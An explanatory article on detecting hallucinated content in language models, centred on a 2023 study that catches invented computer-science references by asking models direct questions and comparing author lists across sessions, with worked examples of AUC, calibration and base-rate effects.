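# Detecting hallucinations in language models by combining direct questions with consistency probes

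## Why a model's answers to several questions can expose a fabrication

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns from a very large body of training text. Such programs produce falsehoods as fluently as truths, including wrong dates, court cases that no court heard, and academic papers that nobody wrote. Researchers call these outputs hallucinations. One way to catch a hallucination is to look up the claim. Another is to ask the same model more questions and examine its answers. A direct question is about the claim itself, such as "Does this paper exist?" A consistency probe is a set of questions whose answers should agree if the model knows the subject, such as "Who wrote this paper?" asked in three separate conversations.

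In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since the real date is in autumn. A reader who saw only one of these answers would have no particular reason to doubt it, but comparing all three would show that at least two were false, without the need to look anything up.

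### Sampling, temperature and separate sessions

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. In a process called sampling, the software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Two runs of the same question can diverge at a single token, after which each continues from its own text.

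A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the draw contains. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ these are the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most probable token, and temperature 0 means, by convention, always taking that token.

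Sampling temperature affects how often a model's answers agree. Suppose a question has three possible one-token answers, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. Two independent draws match with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, which here is 46%. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the chance of a match rises to 65%. At temperature 0 the draws always match. Lowering the temperature adds no information to the model, so agreement at low temperature is weak evidence that an answer is right. For this reason, when Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried both kinds of question on invented computer-science references in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, they used temperature 1 whenever they collected several answers and temperature 0 when they wanted only one.

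In practice even temperature 0 leaves some variation. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from an AI company, researchers sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The cause was mundane. A server handles many users' requests in batches, the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, and the tiny differences that result can tip a close choice between tokens. (Queens is part of New York City, so the two versions don't contradict each other. Any measure of agreement has to cope with that sort of thing.)

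Asking each question in a new conversation is more informative than asking them all in one, because the model bases each answer on all the text in the current conversation. If that text includes its first answer, the model is likely to repeat it, so the second answer adds little information. In a new conversation, the model generates its answer without the first one as input.

### False is not the same as made up

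Hallucination broadly means fluent output that is false or made up, but Agrawal and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for fabricated text with little or no grounding in the training data. A statement is grounded if something in the training data supports it, whether or not it is true. Their example is the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. This is a common misconception, and if the training data states it as fact, a model that repeats it is not hallucinating in the narrower sense. Conversely, a hallucinated title can happen to belong to a real paper outside the training data, but they found such cases quite rare.

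The two senses coincide only if the training data contain no falsehoods, since true text can't support a false claim. Real training data contain many falsehoods. The distinction matters because a consistency probe can miss a falsehood that the model learned in training. A model that has absorbed the myth that people use only 10% of their brains will probably give that figure in every session, so the probe will find no inconsistency.

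Models make things up partly for statistical reasons. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that a model whose probabilities are well calibrated must hallucinate "arbitrary" facts at some minimum rate, however good the data. Arbitrary facts are those, such as birthdays, that nobody could work out from the rest of the data. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a model fresh from its first stage of training to hallucinate on at least 20% of them. Later training could teach the model to write "I don't know" instead. However, most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing never lowers a model's score and sometimes raises it.

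The 2023 proof gives no statistical reason for models to make errors about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, which it says include references to publications. This leaves open the possibility that a model has enough information to expose the references it invents. Agrawal and colleagues reason that if a model can identify its own fabrications when questioned, the fault may lie in how it generates text rather than in what it learned in training.

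Kalai and colleagues provide some theoretical support for this. They prove that a model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate when used to sort statements into valid and invalid, so judging is in that sense easier than writing. This support is limited because the proof sorts statements by checking whether the model's probability for a text exceeds a cut-off, not by asking the model questions. The invalid statements in the proof are also random errors, whereas a detector has to deal with the model's own fabrications, which are plausible more or less by construction.

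### From replies to a score

Direct questions and consistency probes are both black-box methods, which use only the text a model returns and not its token probabilities or internal activations. This matters because many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text, as Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verify when Uncertain*. *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) similarly divides the field into "consistency" methods, "self-reflection" methods (in effect, direct questions) and hybrids of the two.

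Consistency probes come in several forms:

| Form | What one asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect question | A detail of the item, in separate sessions | "Who are the authors of this paper?" |
| Paraphrased question | The original question in other words | "When was she born?", then "What is her date of birth?" |
| Repeated sampling | The identical question, several times, with randomness switched on | "When was she born?", ten times |

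An agreement score then measures how closely the answers match. When Agrawal and colleagues asked who wrote "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", one reply listed four names and another listed three. No name appeared on both lists, so the agreement score for that pair is 0.

Whatever questions it uses, a detector gives each item a single number, the detector score. If a high score means "probably real", items that score below a chosen threshold count as suspected hallucinations. Raising the threshold catches more invented items but also rejects more real ones, and lowering it does the opposite. (Xue and colleagues use high scores for probable hallucinations, but the same logic applies.) To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly use the AUC, also written AUROC. This is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen real item as more likely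 to be real than a randomly chosen invented one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every real item above every invented one gives 1.

### The argument in three premises

The case for these methods comes down to the following.

1. A model that has learned an item gives matching answers to separate questions about it.
2. A model that has not learned the item draws from many plausible answers, so its answers differ.
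3. Direct questions and consistency probes err on different items.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that agreement among the model's answers separates items it knows from items it invented. Together with premise 3, they imply that combining the two signals should separate these items better than either signal does alone.

Xue and colleagues explain the first two premises by how training works. If a model has learned an answer, its probability should concentrate on it. If it hasn't, training will have left something like a spread of probability over the answers that seem plausible. By the formula for matching draws, a model that puts 95% of its probability on one birthday will give the same date in two sessions at least 90% of the time, while a model with its probability spread evenly over 365 days will do so about 0.3% of the time.

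The size of that gap depends on how many plausible answers a question has, which is why the method asks about authors instead of just asking "Is it real?" several times. Even random answers to a yes-or-no question match half the time, and a model that habitually answers "yes" will give matching answers nearly always. Agrawal and colleagues' working hypothesis was that, for an invented reference, several sessions are less likely to agree on the authors than that the reference exists.

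Premise 3 does more work than it may seem to. Take three items with made-up scores, where higher means "probably real":

| Item | Direct question | Agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real but obscure paper | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Invented survey with a plausible title | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Invented near-copy of a famous book | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

The direct question doesn't separate the real paper from the invented survey, and the agreement score ranks the invented near-copy above the real paper. The average of the two puts the real paper first. But if the direct question also wrongly gave the near-copy 0.9, the near-copy would average 0.90 and rank first. Averaging helps only to the extent that the two signals make different errors.

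The three premises are empirical claims about particular models and particular kinds of item, and Agrawal and colleagues report failures of all three. Premise 1 fails when a model has learned a real title but not who wrote it, so its author lists vary even though the paper exists. Premise 2 fails when one wrong answer is much more plausible than the rest. For example, in all three sessions GPT-4 credited a non-existent operations-research textbook to the people who wrote a real one with a similar title. Premise 3 fails because models asked directly tended to accept invented titles that merely sounded plausible, such as those of surveys and book chapters. This weakness partly overlaps with the one that affects the author question, since a title close to a famous one may also sound plausible.

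Even if all three premises held perfectly, the result would only distinguish claims the model had learned from claims it hadn't. Users want to know whether a claim is true, and inferring that requires the further assumption that what the model learned was true. The brain myth is a counterexample to that assumption.

### Witnesses in separate rooms

Questioning witnesses separately and comparing their details is much older than computers. In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders accuse a woman of meeting a lover under a tree. Daniel separates them and asks each which tree it was. One says a mastic and the other an oak, and the contradiction discredits their accusation.

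Agrawal and colleagues based their indirect questions on modern investigative interviewing, which advises detectives to see witnesses one at a time and ask open questions. Two witnesses have far more room to diverge when told "Describe in detail what the suspect was holding" than when asked whether he had a gun in his right hand. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) individually interviewed pairs of people about a restaurant lunch they claimed to have had together. They hypothesized that liars' answers would match less well than truth-tellers' answers, but only on questions the liars had not anticipated.

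The analogy supports the method less than it seems to, because the effect is hard to find in people. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* pools 52 studies with about 4,370 participants in four meta-analyses. Across repeated statements by the same person, liars were about as consistent as truth-tellers (a difference of 0.05 standard deviations). For groups questioned about the same event, the closest case to Daniel's elders, the estimated difference was 0.39, but it was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Comparing statements with outside evidence produced a large effect, 1.38, but a detector that has only the model's own replies can't make that comparison.

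Models differ from liars in ways that could help or hinder a probe. A liar usually knows the truth, remembers the false version and tries to repeat it. A model that invents a paper need not be lying, and there may be no truth about the paper for it to know. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student bluffing on an exam. In a new session, the model also has no record of its earlier answer to stay consistent with. The poor results from interviewing people therefore don't carry over directly, and probing a model might well work better.

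However, when two people independently name the same unlikely tree, the best explanation is usually that both of them saw it. Ten sessions with one model are not independent in this way, because they all use the same learned parameters. Their agreement shows where the model's probability is concentrated, which could result from a hundred catalogue entries for a real book or from an invented title's resemblance to a real one.

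## Fabricated references: one complete experiment

To measure how often a model's agreement reflects knowledge, researchers need an independent way to tell real items from invented ones. They can check references to books and papers with a web search. Publishers want people to find their titles, so a search turns up nearly all the real ones, and most titles are specific enough that an invented one won't match a real one by accident. For these reasons, Agrawal and colleagues proposed references as the fruit fly of hallucination research, a convenient case whose lessons may apply more widely.

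Their 2023 study tested six models that newer ones have long since replaced. These were OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and three sizes of Meta's openly released Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). This section describes the study in detail because it tests both kinds of question, and their average, on the same titles.

### A thousand titles per model

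The researchers drew 200 topics at random from the 543 narrowest in the ACM Computing Classification System, a subject catalogue for computer science. For each topic, they told a model to list five existing references and output only the titles, which gave 1,000 titles per model. Leaving out the authors avoided disputes over how to spell and abbreviate names, and it let the researchers ask about the authors later.

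The researchers labeled each title by searching for it in quotation marks on Microsoft's Bing. They counted the title as invented if Bing returned nothing, and as real otherwise. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues report that they also tried academic indexes such as Semantic Scholar, but that many real papers were missing from them.

Four computer scientists then labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One scientist's labels matched the Bing labels on all 100 titles, and the other three each matched on 99. Under their rules, a title still counted as real if it contained the sort of slip a person might make when citing, such as moving an abbreviation from the front of the title to the end. But a real title with a made-up or missing subtitle counted as invented.

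This check covered only GPT-4, and ChatGPT's labels look a little worse. The paper lists 30 randomly chosen ChatGPT titles that Bing marked as real, and four of them match only loosely. "Quantum entanglement for secure communication", for instance, matched "Quantum entanglement breakthrough could boost encryption, secure communications", which reads like a news headline. If four in 30 is typical, ChatGPT's true fabrication rate was about five percentage points higher than reported. All 30 matches in the corresponding GPT-4 list are exact. In at least one case Bing made the opposite error, marking GPT-4's "Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy" as invented although a manual search found a real work with the identical title. Errors on this scale make the results slightly less accurate but wouldn't overturn them.

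All six models were asked for existing references. By these labels, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and Llama 2 13B, the worst of the six, invented 76.7%.

### From 36 replies to one number

Each model then answered questions about its own 1,000 titles, with every question in a fresh session. The direct question came in three wordings:

- The first asks outright whether the reference exists. The researchers worried about this one, since some chatbots lean heavily towards one answer when a question arrives without context.
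- The second adds that a language model or assistant produced the reference.
- The third also shows the other titles from the same list of five, for comparison.

The researchers collected ten answers to each wording and took the share that contained the word "yes". Blank or irrelevant answers counted as "no". If the three shares are $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, the direct-question score is their mean:

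$$D = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + d_3}{3}$$

The indirect question asks who wrote the reference. Its prompt requests only the names, in a fixed format, and the model answers it in three separate sessions. The same model then receives the answers two at a time and estimates how far the two lists of names overlap, from 0 to 100%, ignoring small differences such as accents and middle initials. Agrawal and colleagues had first tried comparing the names with ordinary string-matching software, which proved inaccurate. With $o_{12}$, $o_{13}$ and $o_{23}$ for the three overlaps, written as fractions, the agreement score is

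$$A = \frac{o_{12} + o_{13} + o_{23}}{3}$$

If either reply in a pair is not a list of authors, the overlap is 0. Three replies that the model can't find the paper therefore get an agreement score of 0, even though they agree perfectly. This exception is sensible because the score is meant to track whether the model has information about the paper, and those replies suggest that it doesn't.

The combined score is the plain average of the two:

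$$C = \frac{A + D}{2}$$

In total this takes 36 replies per title: 30 to the direct questions, three lists of authors and three comparisons.

This example follows one title through the whole experiment. The title, names and numbers are all made up. Suppose a model has listed "Elastic Scheduling for Encrypted Stream Databases", which doesn't exist.

| Question | Replies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, first wording | 9 of 10 contain "yes" | 0.9 |
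| Direct, second wording | 6 of 10 contain "yes" | 0.6 |
| Direct, third wording | 3 of 10 contain "yes" | 0.3 |
| Authors, session 1 | Lena Hoffmann, Raj Patel | |
| Authors, session 2 | Raj Patel, Susan Cho | |
| Authors, session 3 | David Stern, Mei Lin | |
| Overlap of sessions 1 and 2 | One name in common | 0.5 |
| Overlap of sessions 1 and 3 | None | 0 |
| Overlap of sessions 2 and 3 | None | 0 |

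The direct-question score is $(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 0.60$ and the agreement score is $(0.5 + 0 + 0)/3 \approx 0.17$, so the combined score is about 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, this title would pass on the direct-question score alone but be flagged on the combined score. If all three sessions had named Hoffmann and Patel, the agreement score would be 1 and the combined score 0.80, and the invented title would pass.

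The 0.5 in the table is a judgement call, because the prompt doesn't define overlap. The two lists have two names each and share one, which is half of each list but a third of the three distinct names. An answer of 33% would lower the combined score to 0.36, which makes no difference here.

Because the lists are compared in pairs, a single stray answer can remove most of a title's agreement score. If two sessions give identical authors and the third gives entirely different ones, only one of the three pairs matches, so the score is 0.33 rather than 0.67. This is probably why exactly 0.33 appears seven times among the 120 titles whose agreement scores the paper prints.

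### What the scores could tell apart

| Model | Titles invented | Best single question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | First direct wording (AUC 0.887), with the author question close behind (0.878) |
| ChatGPT | 59.6% | Author question |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | Author question |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% | Second direct wording, but weak |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% | Author question, but weak |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.7% | Second direct wording, but weak |

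The gap between GPT-4's two AUC values is too small to be meaningful because their confidence intervals overlap heavily. The researchers distrusted the bare question, but it did best on the strongest model.

The author question was particularly useful for ChatGPT, where Agrawal and colleagues found most of the direct wordings to be of little value. They also applied the scores as a user might, discarding low-scoring titles, and counted how many of the remaining ones were invented. For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, filtering by the author question left a substantially smaller share of invented titles than filtering by any single direct wording. For GPT-4, the two kinds of filter performed about equally well.

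Neither kind of question was effective on the smaller Llama models, and Llama 2 7B gave the worst results. This fits the idea that the method reads out what a model has learned, because a model that has learned few titles and authors gives the method little to use. But size alone doesn't explain the fabrication rates, since Llama 2 7B invented fewer titles than the 13B model.

The combined score had the highest AUC for all six models, which supports the premise that the two kinds of question produce errors on different titles. However, the combined score uses 36 replies and the agreement score only six, so some of the improvement could come from having more replies. The average of the three direct wordings is a partial control, since it already uses 30 replies and adding the author question still improved on it. The agreement score has no similar control. For ChatGPT, where the author question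 was the stronger signal, 30 more replies about authors might have helped as much as the 30 "yes" or "no" answers did.

Each model judged only the titles it had produced itself, so the six AUC values come from six different tests and should be compared with care. GPT-4 may be better at recognising invented titles, or the titles it invents may be easier to recognise.

### Two kinds of mistake

The paper prints agreement scores for four random samples of 30 titles, enough to work out a rough AUC by hand. Sorted by score, they look like this:

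| Sample, by Bing's label | Score 0 | In between | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, invented | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4, real | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, invented | 23 | 6 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, real | 8 | 11 | 11 |

Perfect agreement on an invented title is rare, at one in 30 for each model. Disagreement about a real title is much more common, especially for ChatGPT, which scored 0 on more than a quarter of its real titles. Keeping only the titles with a perfect score would therefore produce a list with few invented titles, but it would also discard 11 of GPT-4's 30 real titles and 19 of ChatGPT's.

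Agrawal and colleagues argue that this is preferable, since in many applications catching inventions matters more than recognising every real reference. But the real references lost are probably not random. GPT-4's perfect scores include *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, *Database System Concepts* and *The Emperor's New Mind*, all well-known books. Its two real titles with a score of 0 are "Concurrent Separation Logic for Pipelined Parallelization" and "High-Level Synthesis for Real-time Digital Signal Processing". Thirty titles are too few to be sure, but a model probably remembers who wrote a famous textbook better than who wrote a specialised paper. If so, a filter of this kind would favour well-known references, which researchers need the least help finding.

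The rarer error is harder to spot from the replies. GPT-4 kept crediting a non-existent operations-research textbook, *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote *Introduction to Operations Research*. It also invented *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization* and, in two out of three sessions, credited it to John W. Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*. If the third answer shared no names with the other two, that title would score only 0.33 in the pairwise comparison, so one differing answer may be enough to expose this kind of invention.

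Resemblance to a real title isn't enough to produce agreement. Many of the invented titles were mash-ups of existing ones, and most of those in the samples still scored 0. Two of ChatGPT's inventions were each a real title with something added, but "Robust Control for Nonlinear Time-Delay Systems with Faults" scored 0 and "Design and Implementation of Digital Libraries: Technological Challenges and Solutions" scored 1. The model probably must also know who wrote the real work before it can consistently misattribute the invented one to them. A similar real title can also be hard to find. GPT-4's "Digital Decisions: The Intersection of e-Government and American Federalism" scored 0.78, but a manual search found no similar title.

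### What it cost

The experiment cost $412 at May 2023 prices, excluding the Llama models, which ran on a machine with eight graphics processors. GPT-3 cost $258, GPT-4 $74, ChatGPT $5, and 3,000 Bing searches $75.

Questioning GPT-4 cost about 7.4 cents per title, compared with 2.5 cents for looking the title up. The search was also more reliable, so the researchers used it as the standard of truth. Only ChatGPT, at half a cent per title, was cheaper than searching.

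Much of the token use was avoidable. With GPT-4, the third direct wording used 43% of all the tokens because every prompt repeated the list of five titles. Of the nearly 2,270 tokens used per title, the first wording took about 290 and the author question about 580. The first wording alone gave an AUC of 0.887 with roughly an eighth of the tokens.

Agrawal and colleagues call their method "impractically expensive" and agree that, for detection alone, consulting a publication index would be more accurate. They were more interested in what the replies show about the model, and in the possibility of checking claims that no index covers. The experiment doesn't test the method on such claims, since it covers only computer-science references.

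### Fabricated references in 2025 and 2026

Current models still invent references, though how many depends heavily on what researchers ask for and what they count. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercially available models for references in four fields and checked 69,557 citations against three scholarly databases. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined the web addresses cited by ten systems that can search the web.

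| Study | What counts as fabricated | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | A title with no exact match in a web search | 46.8% (GPT-4) | 76.7% (Llama 2 13B) |
| Naser | A citation with no close match on title, authors and year | 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) | 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Rao and colleagues | A dead web address with no archived copy | 3.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search) | 13.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro in its "deep research" mode) |

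The task can matter as much as the model, so these rows don't establish a steady decline. Walters and Wilder, cited in Naser's survey of earlier work, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews and found that 55% and 18% of the references, respectively, were fabricated. The GPT-4 rate is well under half what Agrawal and colleagues found for that model. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark, of 13 models, with rates from 14% to 95%.

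Comparisons within Naser's audit are safer, because every model received the same prompts. GPT-5-mini's fabrication rate was 11.4%, far below the 45.3% of the older GPT-4o-mini. Among Anthropic's small models, the rate rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. The OpenAI and Anthropic models in the audit are all small, so these rates may not apply to the two companies' strongest models. The rates are also probably a little too high, because when Naser had a model with web search recheck 75 of the citations classed as fabricated, it found that eight were real.

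All ten models fabricated more when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" references than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. Naser reports rates of 74.1% and 55.0%. Both are well above the overall rate of about 42% implied by the audit's totals, so they presumably describe only part of the data. The finding that models fabricate more when asked for recent work is therefore more trustworthy than the rates themselves. It also makes sense, since the training data will contain fewer mentions of a recent paper.

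Web search lowers these rates, but models still invent references. Rao and colleagues found that models with ordinary search invented 4.8% of the web addresses they cited. Two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7%, although one of them accounted for most of that. Some of these addresses may belong to real pages that the web archive never saved. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking whether a link works, dead links fell below 1% of the total. The tool can't detect whether the linked page supports the claim.

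Some fabrications end up in scientific papers. According to *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), one investigation sampled 300 submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, and found at least one AI hallucination in 60 of them. GPTZero, a company that makes detection software, found over 100 hallucinated citations in papers already published at NeurIPS, another leading conference.

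Most current tools for this problem look references up. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes one that compares each field of a citation with the Semantic Scholar index, and reports that the author field is the decisive one. The 2023 study also compared authors, but with the model's own second answer instead of a database record. Looking references up can also reveal corrupted details in citations of real papers, which the 2023 procedure could not. Such citations made up 27% of a set of fabricated citations from NeurIPS papers. A detector that receives only the title would correctly judge many of these references to be real and miss the error.

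Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 2023 procedure on current models, so the figure of 0.887 describes a version of GPT-4 that is more than three years old. The most similar method is a filter that Naser tested, which keeps only the citations that a model repeats in at least two of three answers to the same prompt. Of those citations, 88.9% were real, compared with 58% of all citations. The filter applies repeated sampling to the list of references itself, without further questions, and it presumably favours famous works just as the author question does.

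Naser also trained a small classifier to recognise fabricated citations from their wording and format alone. It reached an AUC of 0.876, or 0.834 on models absent from its training data. The citations and labels differ from those of 2023, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with GPT-4's 0.878 and 0.887, but such a classifier could serve as a baseline, which the 2023 study lacks. Invented titles in the 2023 samples tend to sound generic ("Network Services: Management Strategies and Techniques"), so the direct question could succeed partly because of how a title sounds, without any memory of the work. Rerunning the study with such a classifier could show how much the questions add.

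## How detectors are scored: AUC and other measures

An AUC such as GPT-4's 0.878 summarizes how well a detector ranks items across all thresholds. A user works with one threshold at a time and mostly wants to know things like how many of the flagged titles really are invented. AUC doesn't show this, but other measures do. All of these measures, including AUC, need labels showing which items are real, and bad labels can make a detector look much better or worse than it is.

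### The ROC curve and the area under it

A detector keeps the titles that score at or above its threshold and flags the rest. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of real titles kept against the share of invented titles kept as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest.

The agreement scores that Agrawal and colleagues print for 30 real and 30 invented GPT-4 titles are enough to draw a small ROC curve:

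| Keep titles that score | Real titles kept (of 30) | Invented titles kept (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.78 or more | 20 | 2 |
| 0.5 or more | 21 | 3 |
| 0.17 or more | 25 | 4 |
| Anything above 0 | 28 | 4 |
| Anything at all | 30 | 30 |

This curve plots the share of real titles kept, on the vertical axis, against the share of invented titles kept, on the horizontal axis. It climbs steeply, and at one threshold the detector keeps 93% of the real titles and 13% of the invented ones. A detector that scored titles at random would keep about equal shares of both at every threshold, so its curve would be the diagonal, with an area of 0.5 beneath it.

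The AUC is the area under the curve. It also equals the average number of points per pair when every real title is compared with every invented one. Thirty real and thirty invented titles make 900 pairs. A pair earns one point if the real title scores higher, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise.

| Score of the invented title | Number of such titles | Result against the 30 real titles | Points |
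|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 28 wins, 2 ties (29 points each) | 754 |
| 0.17 | 1 | 25 wins | 25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 21 wins | 21 |
| 0.78 | 1 | 19 wins, 1 tie | 19.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 19 ties | 9.5 |
| Total | 30 | | 829 |

The AUC is therefore 829/900, or 0.921. That is higher than the study's 0.878 for all of GPT-4's titles, but 60 titles are too few for a precise estimate. DeLong's formula, which the study used for its confidence intervals, gives a standard error of about 0.036 here and a 95% interval of roughly 0.85 to 0.99. The sample's even split between real and invented titles doesn't explain the gap. Each comparison takes one title of each kind, so the mix doesn't affect the AUC.

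The same count for ChatGPT's 60 titles gives 725.5 points out of 900, an AUC of 0.806. Most of the difference comes from the eight real titles for which ChatGPT's agreement score was 0.

### Ties

In 72 of the 900 GPT-4 pairs, both titles have the same score. Counting each tie as half a point is fair because guessing at random would earn that on average, but the AUC alone doesn't show how many pairs are tied. The AUC would be 0.961 if every tie were counted in favor of the real title and 0.881 if every tie were counted in favor of the invented one. ChatGPT's sample has 201 ties, and its AUC would range from 0.918 to 0.694 under the same two assumptions.

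Ties are common when a score can take only a few values. The extreme case is a single "yes" or "no". If a model answers "yes" for a share $r$ of real titles and a share $f$ of invented ones, the AUC is

$$\frac{1 + r - f}{2}$$

Reducing GPT-4's agreement scores to pass or fail at 0.5 gives $r = 0.7$ and $f = 0.1$, so the AUC drops from 0.921 to 0.80 even though the replies are the same. Ten "yes" or "no" replies to one wording allow eleven different scores, and the average of three wordings allows 31. Comparing a one-reply detector with a thirty-reply detector therefore partly measures how many different scores each can give. Some of the AUC gained by averaging two kinds of score may likewise come just from breaking ties.

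### Base rates

With a threshold of 0.5, the sample keeps 21 of the 30 real titles and three of the 30 invented ones. The detector flags 90% of inventions, which sounds good, but it also flags 30% of real titles. Whether that makes a flag trustworthy depends on how common inventions are to begin with. For 1,000 titles:

| | 46.8% invented, as for GPT-4 | 5% invented |
|---|---|---|
| Invented titles flagged | 421 of 468 | 45 of 50 |
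| Real titles flagged | 160 of 532 | 285 of 950 |
| Share of flagged titles that are invented | 73% | 14% |

These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the 90% and 30% stay the same as invented titles become rarer. On that assumption, a user who deletes every flagged title will delete mostly invented titles in the left-hand column, but about six real titles for each invented one in the right-hand column, even though the AUC is the same in both.

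This matters more as models improve. Naser found a fabrication rate of 11.4% for GPT-5-mini. At that rate, about 28% of flagged items would be fabricated. A detector that was useful for an error-prone model can therefore raise too many false alarms on a more accurate one, even if it ranks items just as well.

### What remains after filtering

Someone compiling a bibliography cares less about the flagged titles than about the ones left over. Agrawal and colleagues therefore also plotted the false discovery rate, the share of kept titles that are invented, against the share of all titles kept. Applying the sample's rates to a list that is 46.8% invented gives these points (again by arithmetic):

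| Keep titles that score | Share of all titles kept | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 35% | 4% |
| 0.5 or more | 42% | 11% |
| Anything above 0 | 56% | 11% |
| Anything at all | 100% | 46.8% |

For a user who can tolerate about one invented title in every nine returned, keeping everything above 0 is better than using the more natural-looking threshold of 0.5, because it returns a third more titles at the same false discovery rate. With only 30 titles of each kind, the exact tie between those two rows is luck, but the AUC alone would not show this difference between thresholds.

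Ties limit this curve too. The strictest threshold keeps the 35% of titles tied for the highest score, so no threshold can produce a shorter list with a smaller share of hallucinations. Agrawal and colleagues drew the curve below 35% by choosing at random among those titles.

A related measure suits question answering, where a detector may decide which questions a model should decline. Rejection accuracy is the model's accuracy on the X% of questions that the detector rates as safest, which are the ones a user would see answered. Xue and colleagues average it over all values of X to get the area under the rejection-accuracy curve, or AURAC. If "invented" is read as "wrong", rejection accuracy is one minus the false discovery rate, so AURAC condenses the previous curve into one number.

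Unlike AUC, AURAC mixes the quality of the detector with that of the model. If a share $a$ of the model's answers are correct, a detector that guesses at random has an AURAC of about $a$. A perfect detector keeps only correct answers until they run out, after which the accuracy is $a/X$, and the area comes to

$$a + \int_a^1 \frac{a}{X}\,dX = a - a\ln a$$

When a model is right 53.2% of the time, a detector's AURAC can range from 0.53 for random guessing to 0.87 for perfect detection. When the model is right 95% of the time, the range is 0.95 to 0.999. A detector that guesses at random can therefore score 0.95 if the model is accurate enough, so AURAC is best used to compare detectors on the same set of answers.

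### Calibration

Users often want to read a score as a probability. A score is calibrated if, among items that score 0.8, about 80% are real. AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every agreement score in the GPT-4 sample by ten would leave the AUC at 0.921, but the highest-scoring titles would score 0.1 even though 95% of them are real.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. One sorts the items into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of real items there, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

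$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{share real in } b - \text{average score in } b\,\bigr|$$

Three bins are enough for the GPT-4 sample:

| Score | Titles | Average score | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 0 | 7% |
| Between 0 and 1 | 12 | 0.39 | 75% |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 95% |

The ECE is about 0.12, and most of it comes from the middle bin, where the scores greatly understate how good a sign partial agreement is. Agrawal and colleagues explicitly did not assume that their scores were calibrated, since they considered every possible threshold.

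ECE has an obvious loophole. A detector that gave all 60 titles a score of 0.5 would have an ECE of 0, because half of them are real, and an AUC of 0.5, because it can't tell any of them apart. The Brier score is harder to fool. With $p_i$ for the score of item $i$ and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the item is real and 0 if it isn't, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The constant detector gets 0.25, and the agreement scores get 0.136. The Brier score depends on both how well calibrated the probabilities are and how well they separate real from invented, so a poor score alone doesn't show which of the two a detector lacks.

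Calibration also depends on the base rate. In the balanced sample, a title that scores 0 is probably invented. If only 5% of titles were invented, and real and invented titles still scored 0 at the same rates, about 59% of the titles scoring 0 would be real. This figure is rough because only two real titles in the sample scored 0. Getting usable probabilities requires adjusting the scores with labelled examples from the setting where the detector will run.

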